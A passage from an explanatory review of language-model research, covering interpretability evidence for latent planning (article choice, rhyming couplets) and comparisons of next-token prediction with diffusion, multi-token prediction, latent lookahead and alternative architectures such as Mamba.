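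In the main test, models had to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun that the sentence implied but didn't state. "An" was correct in 105 of 458 examples. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". The researchers used transcoders to find features for the expected noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in examples that the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features had no such effect.

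Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the vector for "accountant" promotes "an" without any planning, just because the two words' vectors happen to be similar. They froze all the other features, so that the noun's features could only affect the output directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a stock phrase, but that is less plausible for their second task, in which the model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and has to write "there is 1". Smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

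Hanna and Ameisen used instruction-tuned models in their main experiments, but also compared their performance with that of the base models. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", so this skill doesn't depend on post-training. The instruction-tuned models were far better at the counting task. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", changing the noun's features had little effect, mainly because the models had few such features. In Chinese, the researchers swapped features between ten sentences to change the measure word (a unit word that comes before a noun), which worked 52% of the time in the largest model.

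Nainani and colleagues used a similar approach on computer code in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), looking for planning features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

### Planning a whole line

Rhyming couplets require a model to prepare further ahead, and studies of them disagree. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both the base and instruction-tuned versions of all but one. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines. They then steered a model from one rhyme to another by adding the difference between the two averages to its activations at the end of a new first line. For instance, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

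In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed. To test whether the earlier words in the line had prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the missing word. For example, "Bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even when the first line is missing. With lines written without steering, all 23 models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, and with steered lines they produced the new sound at similar rates. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, though less strongly than larger ones.

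The test can't fully separate sound from meaning. "Light", "night" and "bright" rhyme and have related meanings, so a vector for "-ight" might fill a line with images of light, making "light" a likely ending. The researchers found a similar effect in question answering, where this is less of a problem. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a noun such as "whale" instead of "elephant" also changed the article ("a" or "an") before the noun.

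Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about planning in couplets. In the Qwen-3 models they studied, features for the rhyme sound were active at the end of the first line, but the models usually began the second line without using them. Near the end of the second line, other features caused attention heads to retrieve the sound from the first line. Replacing the rhyme features made the largest models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The replacement also changed words in the middle of the line, but with the features still replaced, the models produced the new rhyme equally often after the original words and after the changed ones.

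These results conflict less than they appear to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, which gave it a direct source for the rhyme. This could have hidden a modest contribution from the words in between, which Maar and colleagues' test was better able to detect. Hanna and Ameisen also set a higher standard, asking whether models planned reliably, while Maar and colleagues looked for any effect above chance. Both papers found that larger models planned more.

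Models may also plan more than one word ahead but less than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found that, in some couplets, a feature for "night" was already active when the model wrote "in the". They also strengthened features of this kind while models continued simple stories. The largest model produced the word the feature stood for in a coherent sentence, with earlier words that suited it, in only about 10% of cases.

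### Where the rhyme is stored

The Anthropic study located Haiku's plan at the line break, but it didn't examine the last word of the first line. In most open models, the activations at that word seem to determine the rhyme. Ma and Rui ran models on pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. After "fright", a successful swap would produce a second line that rhymes with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers swapped the activations in every layer.

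| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

A probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in the three largest models, but only Gemma 3 27B clearly relied on it there. In that model, swaps at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30, where swaps at the line break started to work. Five attention heads carried nearly all the information from the last word to the line break. These estimates come from only five pairs of lines, and the effect varied considerably between pairs.

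Maar and colleagues found the same pattern with steering. Only Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, responded strongly at the line break. Size can't fully explain this, since Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 3 27B can use either the line break or the last word to plan its rhyme. It still planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to one of them, and its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both.

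How strongly a swap supports planning depends on where it is made. Swapping the activations at the last word of the previous line gives the model a different word to rhyme with. A model that ignored the rhyme until the end of its own line and then looked back would respond in the same way, so high numbers in the middle column are weak evidence of planning. The line break contains no word to rhyme with, so a strong effect there shows that the model had moved information about the rhyme to that position before starting its line. It still might not use that information until the end of the line, so evidence of planning also has to include changes in the words before the rhyming word.

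### The role of post-training

Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on measures of planning, but the instruction-tuned models also rhymed more reliably, which alone would raise their scores. Ma and Rui don't specify whether their models were instruction-tuned, so the clearest evidence that pretraining is enough for latent planning comes from Maar and colleagues' base models, which showed real but usually weaker effects.

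Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining might provide only a weak incentive to plan ahead. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", teacher forcing supplies the correct "an", so the next prediction is easy and the mistake raises the loss on only one token. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a", so poor preparation can spoil the whole answer. None of these studies tested this idea by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

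### Whether models compare alternatives

None of these experiments shows a language model evaluating several future words and choosing among them within a forward pass. The closest evidence is Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit", which suggests that a second rhyme was available. But a model can associate both words with "grab it" without evaluating either, and suppressing the stronger association would leave the other to determine the line.

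Choosing between "a" and "an" doesn't require a comparison either. Suppose a model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.6 and "bookkeeper" 0.4 as the noun after the article. Like a Bayesian predictor, it can add up the probabilities of the nouns that take each article, which gives 0.6 for "an" and 0.4 for "a". The surrounding program then draws one article at random with those probabilities, and the noun has to fit it. The random draw therefore makes the choice, even though the finished sentence looks as if the model had settled on a noun in advance.

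Every forward pass ends with a score for each token in the vocabulary. This amounts to search over continuations only if the model computes the scores by working out where different options lead. To demonstrate this, researchers would need to find representations of at least two candidate endings and an internal estimate of how good each one is, then show that changing an estimate changes which ending the model writes. The experiments on the chess network Leela and the path-star task didn't show this either.

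## What happens when the objective or the architecture is changed

Nearly all of today's large language models combine next-token prediction, a transformer and a very large amount of text, so studying these models alone can't show which of the three their abilities depend on. Researchers therefore change one and keep the others the same. A fair comparison would give both models the same text, number of parameters and amount of computation. But some methods do more arithmetic per token than others, so researchers often can't match all three, and which model does better can depend on what they match.

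### Predicting hidden tokens

The oldest alternative to next-token prediction is masked prediction. In 2018 researchers at Google hid about 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained BERT to predict them from the text on both sides. Fine-tuned, such models did very well at tasks like classifying sentences, but they were poorly suited to writing text. In 2022 Thomas Wang and colleagues compared the two objectives in models with over 5 billion parameters, trained on over 170 billion tokens. Next-token transformers were best at tasks they had not trained on when tested straight after pretraining, but after further training on a mixture of tasks, the best models were ones that had started with masked prediction.

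Diffusion language models turn masked prediction into a way of writing. For each passage, the training program picks a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The network then predicts the hidden tokens, with the loss

L = −(1/r) · Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions.

A model trained to fill in masked tokens generates text by starting with a row of masks and replacing them over several steps, often several tokens at a time. A ten-token sentence gives a next-token model ten contexts to learn from, but there are 1,024 ways to mask it.

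This loss, averaged over all maskings, equals the log loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in random order. Next-token training is the special case where the order is always left to right.

### The cost in computation

A widely quoted study by Shen Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation as next-token models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 transformers of up to 2.1 billion parameters, using the same text for every method. At each of five computing budgets, they tried a range of model sizes and estimated the loss at the best size.

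| Type of diffusion model | Computation needed to match a next-token model |
|---|---|
| Whole passage, scored in random order | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they would fill in the tokens | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The second row is a fairer measure than the first because a diffusion model usually fills in the token it is most confident about, rather than writing in random order. These large multiples correspond to modest differences in loss. At the largest budget, the fitted curves give about 2.38 nats per token for next-token models and 2.78 for whole-passage diffusion. Loss falls so slowly with computation that a next-token model reaches 2.78 with less than a tenth of that budget.

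The block models write their blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within a block, so as the blocks shrink, the models become more like next-token models and the gap narrows. Wang and colleagues compared the designs carefully, counting every operation, including those in attention. However, for the block models in the table, they also tuned how many layers read the earlier text and how many filled in the block, a choice the other designs don't have.

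The budgets were also small by current standards. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) still lists it as an open question whether diffusion scales as well as next-token prediction when text is plentiful. The kind of corruption may matter too. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), masking tokens worked about as well as replacing them with random ones when computation was limited, but random replacement did better when text was limited.

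*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) suggests two reasons why next-token training takes less compute than diffusion training. First, the training signal is denser, because every token is a target, whereas diffusion hides and predicts only half the tokens on average. Second, the network can specialise in one order instead of learning to predict in any order. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) adds that left to right is an especially good order, citing evidence that it gives a lower loss on web text than other orders.

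The denser signal probably explains only part of the gap, since it provides only twice as many targets and the gap is a factor of 12.8. Parallel training doesn't explain the gap, because a diffusion model also predicts all its targets in one pass.

### When text is scarce

The ranking can reverse in favor of diffusion models when researchers limit the amount of text instead of the computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, for up to 800 passes over the same text. With 100 million tokens of text, the best next-token model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The computation diffusion models needed to catch up grew roughly as the amount of text to the power 2.17, so doubling the text multiplied the required computation by about 4.5.

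Ni and colleagues found the same reversal in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Next-token models did better when text was plentiful, but a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the next-token model on coding tests. However, they estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as much computation as next-token training to reach its best performance.

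Both groups used training settings developed for next-token models, which they thought might put diffusion at a disadvantage. But those settings protected only weakly against memorising the text. A next-token model needs such protection when it is trained on the same passages many times, while a diffusion model gets some automatically because each pass hides different tokens.

Later studies strengthened that protection with weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on models with 0.6 billion parameters that read 3 billion tokens 120 times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compared the two objectives under weak and strong weight decay, using models with 257 million parameters trained on 100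 million tokens.

| Comparison | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, weak weight decay (loss) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, strong weight decay (loss) | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| Gao and colleagues, standard settings (average accuracy on six tests) | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, next-token model with dropout | 51.3% | not tested |

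The fairest of these comparisons, the one with strong weight decay, is roughly a tie. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's loss, so the small difference doesn't show that diffusion was worse. The researchers had tuned the weight decay for the next-token model. Results were similar with 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's earlier lead in these small models therefore seems to have come from using too little regularization in the next-token models, though nobody has repeated the test on the larger models that Ni and colleagues used.

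The studies disagree about why diffusion resists memorising. Gao and colleagues hid input tokens at random but kept the next-token loss, and the model's average accuracy was 48.0%, almost the same as diffusion's. This suggests that hiding the input matters more than predicting in many orders. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from hiding tokens, but when they trained an ordinary model on 16 different orders of the same text, its loss came close to diffusion's. The two groups hid tokens in different ways and trained for different lengths of time, which may explain the conflict.

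Models can get some of the benefit while still training on next-token prediction. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, adding a second next-token loss on partly hidden text lowered the loss of a strongly regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered its best loss from 4.015 to 3.841. They used very light weight decay, so stronger weight decay might have achieved part of this improvement.

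Training repeatedly on the same text also weakens the link between loss and task performance. Ni and colleagues found that a next-token model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving after its loss on new text began to rise. This can happen because accuracy depends on the gap between the answers. If the model's log loss rises from 3 to 4 nats on the correct answer and from 3.5 to 6 on the wrong one, both answers become less probable, but the gap in favor of the correct answer grows from 0.5 to 2 nats.

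### Predicting further ahead

Another change keeps the left-to-right order but adds targets beyond the next token. In multi-token prediction, as Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta designed it in 2024, several output heads share one transformer. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. With k heads, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) · Σ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), summed over m = 1 to k.

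The later heads don't receive the tokens in between. In the path-star example, the correct path is 5, 8, 2, 7, 4. At node 5, the second head has to predict 2 before 8 is in the context, so it can't use the shortcut of looking up the edge that leaves 8.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters, mostly on code, and counted the extra heads as part of each model's size. Their largest model solved 12% more problems on one coding benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. Small models didn't benefit, and the results on ordinary language were mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used a version of this method in DeepSeek-V3, which predicts the extra token with a separate module. DeepSeek-V3 can generate text without this module, so any improvement in its ordinary output comes from what the shared network learned in training.

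Huang and colleagues examined why the method helps. They generated text with the first head alone, so the trained models still produced one token at a time. On two-arm stars with five-node paths, training with two heads on 500,000 examples raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. Multi-token prediction also did better in most of their tests on branching trees, which don't have the shortcut. In a harder puzzle, the model had to make each variable true or false so that every logical condition held. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with one head to 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

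Huang and colleagues argue that predicting a second token gives the first layer a training signal that does not depend on the second layer. They analysed a two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes: start, middle and goal. The second target is the goal, which is already in the prompt, so an extra head attached to the first layer can predict it if that layer learns to fetch it. The second layer then only has to find the node with an edge leading to the goal. With next-token prediction alone, the first layer gets no training signal for fetching the goal until the second layer can use it. The proof covers only this tiny network, but they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer.

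The same help can come from the data, with no change to the network. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes copying later tokens to earlier points in the training sequences. In the path-star example, a training answer might give "2, 7" between two special markers before it gave the path. The researchers left the difficult first step, 8, out of the inserted tokens so that the model couldn't copy it. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 200,000 sequences with the usual cross-entropy loss, excluding only the opening marker from the loss.

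For stars with 20 arms and five-node paths, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote the path directly. On two-arm stars with ten-node paths, accuracy was still 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own subgoal. Like Frydenlund's experiments, these results show that ordinary teacher forcing can teach the task if the data are suitable. The comparison used the same number of examples, but the changed examples contained extra information about the solution, and the researchers used their knowledge of the task to decide where to put it.

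*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes latent lookahead, a method that gives the model extra computation before a token as well as extra targets. At chosen positions, the model feeds its final vector back in as if it were a token, and repeats this several times. Training pushes these hidden steps to predict the next several tokens. The steps can attend to one another in both directions, so information about a later token can change the prediction of the first one. The table compares latent lookahead with ordinary training and with a model that gets the same number of blank extra tokens.

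| Task | Next-token training | Blank extra tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logical questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The blank-token control shows that a longer context isn't enough. But the model can process blank tokens all at once, whereas latent lookahead runs one step after another, so some of latent lookahead's advantage may come from longer sequential computation rather than from the future targets. Noci and colleagues report that the hidden steps can represent several possible states at once, though this alone isn't search in the strict sense.

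In ordinary text, the next token still seems to be the most useful target. Chen and colleagues trained their small model to predict one of the next five tokens, chosen at random for each passage. When all five were equally likely, the best loss was 4.016, no better than standard training. When nearer tokens were chosen more often, the loss fell to 3.870. A token five places ahead is often hard to guess, so giving it equal weight may take training away from the predictions the model is later tested on.

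### Learning from generated text

The objectives described so far all train on real text. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on what it generates, and in 2025 several groups moved it closer to pretraining. Researchers at Microsoft had a model write out its reasoning before predicting the next token of a text, and rewarded it when the prediction was correct. A group at NVIDIA rewarded the increase in the true token's log probability, so reasoning that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 received a reward of 1 bit. This reward can be computed on ordinary text without anyone checking an answer.

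Both groups reported better reasoning, but they started from models already trained on large amounts of text. Their results show that rewards can add to next-token pretraining, not that they can replace it. A network with random weights would almost never earn a reward.

Energy-based fine-tuning compares completions by their features. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, start from the problem that teacher forcing never tests a model on its own output. They found that the completions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters became less like real ones as they got longer. To correct this, they have the model write several eight-token completions of each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model turns each completion into a vector of features, φ. The loss is

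‖average φ of the model's completions − average φ of real completions‖²,

averaged over prompts. In practice, a completion earns a higher reward the more its features resemble those of the real text, and a lower one the more they resemble those of the model's other completions. The second part stops the model from writing the same thing every time. With rich enough features, only the true distribution minimises this loss, so it has the same ideal solution as cross-entropy. The researchers train on both losses together.

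The experiments used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On coding problems, the method matched reinforcement learning that used test results as rewards, without running any tests itself. It also gave a lower cross-entropy on held-out text than ordinary fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning increased cross-entropy. So two objectives with the same ideal solution can produce different networks in practice.

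The comparison covers only fine-tuning, and the method relies on next-token pretraining for both the starting model and the features. Each update also requires generating and comparing several completions, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, so the two methods use different amounts of computation for the same number of updates.

### Other architectures with the same objective

Next-token prediction also works in networks without attention. An older recurrent network such as an LSTM keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and has to update it one token at a time, which makes it slow to train on modern chips. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size summary, but they update it by a rule that a chip can compute for many positions in parallel.

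In 2024 researchers at NVIDIA trained Mamba models and transformers with 8 billion parameters on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many tasks, but were worse at copying from the context and learning from examples in it. In one test, the models had to retrieve a phone number from a long list in the prompt. A transformer can look back at the list, but a recurrent network such as Mamba must already have stored the number in its summary of the text. A hybrid that combined Mamba layers with a few attention layers did better on average than the transformer.

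This comparison is fair and at a useful scale, so much of what a language model learns doesn't depend on the transformer, though attention helps a model use a long context precisely. The models that succeeded at this scale could all train on many positions in parallel, which is probably a practical requirement for any competing architecture.

MesaNet builds optimisation into the architecture through the mesa-layer, which fits a small model to the context by solving a least-squares problem with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method. In language models with up to about 1 billion parameters, it predicted text better than earlier recurrent designs, particularly on tasks that needed a long context, but used more computation when generating text. The result shows that fitting a small model to the context helps predict real language as well as artificial sequences. It doesn't show that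 ordinary transformers do the same, because the designers built the solver into MesaNet.

Energy-Based Transformers, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, make each prediction by explicit optimisation. The network gives a score, called an energy, to a context paired with a candidate prediction. It starts from a random prediction and changes it by gradient descent to lower the energy. Training adjusts the network so that this process ends at the true next token. The network can take more steps on harder predictions.

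The researchers reported that the model's loss fell up to 35% faster than a standard transformer's as they increased resources such as data and model size. This doesn't mean its loss is lower for the same amount of computation. Each training step takes several times as much computation, because training has to follow the effect of the weights through all the steps used to optimise each prediction. The claim that the method would overtake transformers relies on extending the curves well beyond the sizes tested. The success of ordinary transformers shows that good language modelling doesn't require explicitly optimising each prediction.

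### The part played by the data

The training text itself may explain why a model learns to use examples in its prompt. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested this by training a transformer on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by a ninth, whose label it had to predict. The transformer could succeed by memorising each character's label, or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label. To tell which it had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters with newly assigned labels.

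The network learned to use the context when the data were bursty, meaning that a character that appeared once in a sequence was likely to appear there again. Having many rare characters, variation in how each was drawn, and labels that changed between sequences also helped. All of these make memorising harder or the context more useful. Text has similar properties. A surname may be rare in general but appear 20 times in one article, and a word such as "bank" can change its meaning from one document to the next.

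There was usually a trade-off between memorising and using the context. The network did both well only when the frequencies of the characters followed a skewed distribution like that of words, in which a few are very common and most are rare. It is worth memorising the common characters, but the rare ones are easier to handle from the context.

Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the same data, and these didn't learn to use the context. They concluded that both the data and the transformer were necessary. Later work weakened the claim that the transformer was necessary. In 2023 Ivan Lee and colleagues found that several other designs, including recurrent and state-space networks, could learn from examples in the context on a range of artificial tasks, though some did so less reliably than others.

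In 2024 Yanda Chen and colleagues used real text to test how training data affects few-shot learning. They looked for parallel structures, which are phrases in the same document that follow a similar pattern, such as two sentences that each give a country and its capital. Removing these from the training text of small language models reduced their accuracy on few-shot prompts by 51%, while removing random text reduced it by 2%. The objective and the architecture stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that few-shot learning depends on patterns in the text.

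Chan and colleagues' networks learned to use examples even though they were trained only on the final label of each sequence. A network can therefore learn this ability without predicting every token, if its data consist of suitable tasks. Ordinary text doesn't mark where such tasks begin or which token is the answer, but a model that predicts every token can learn from them wherever they occur.
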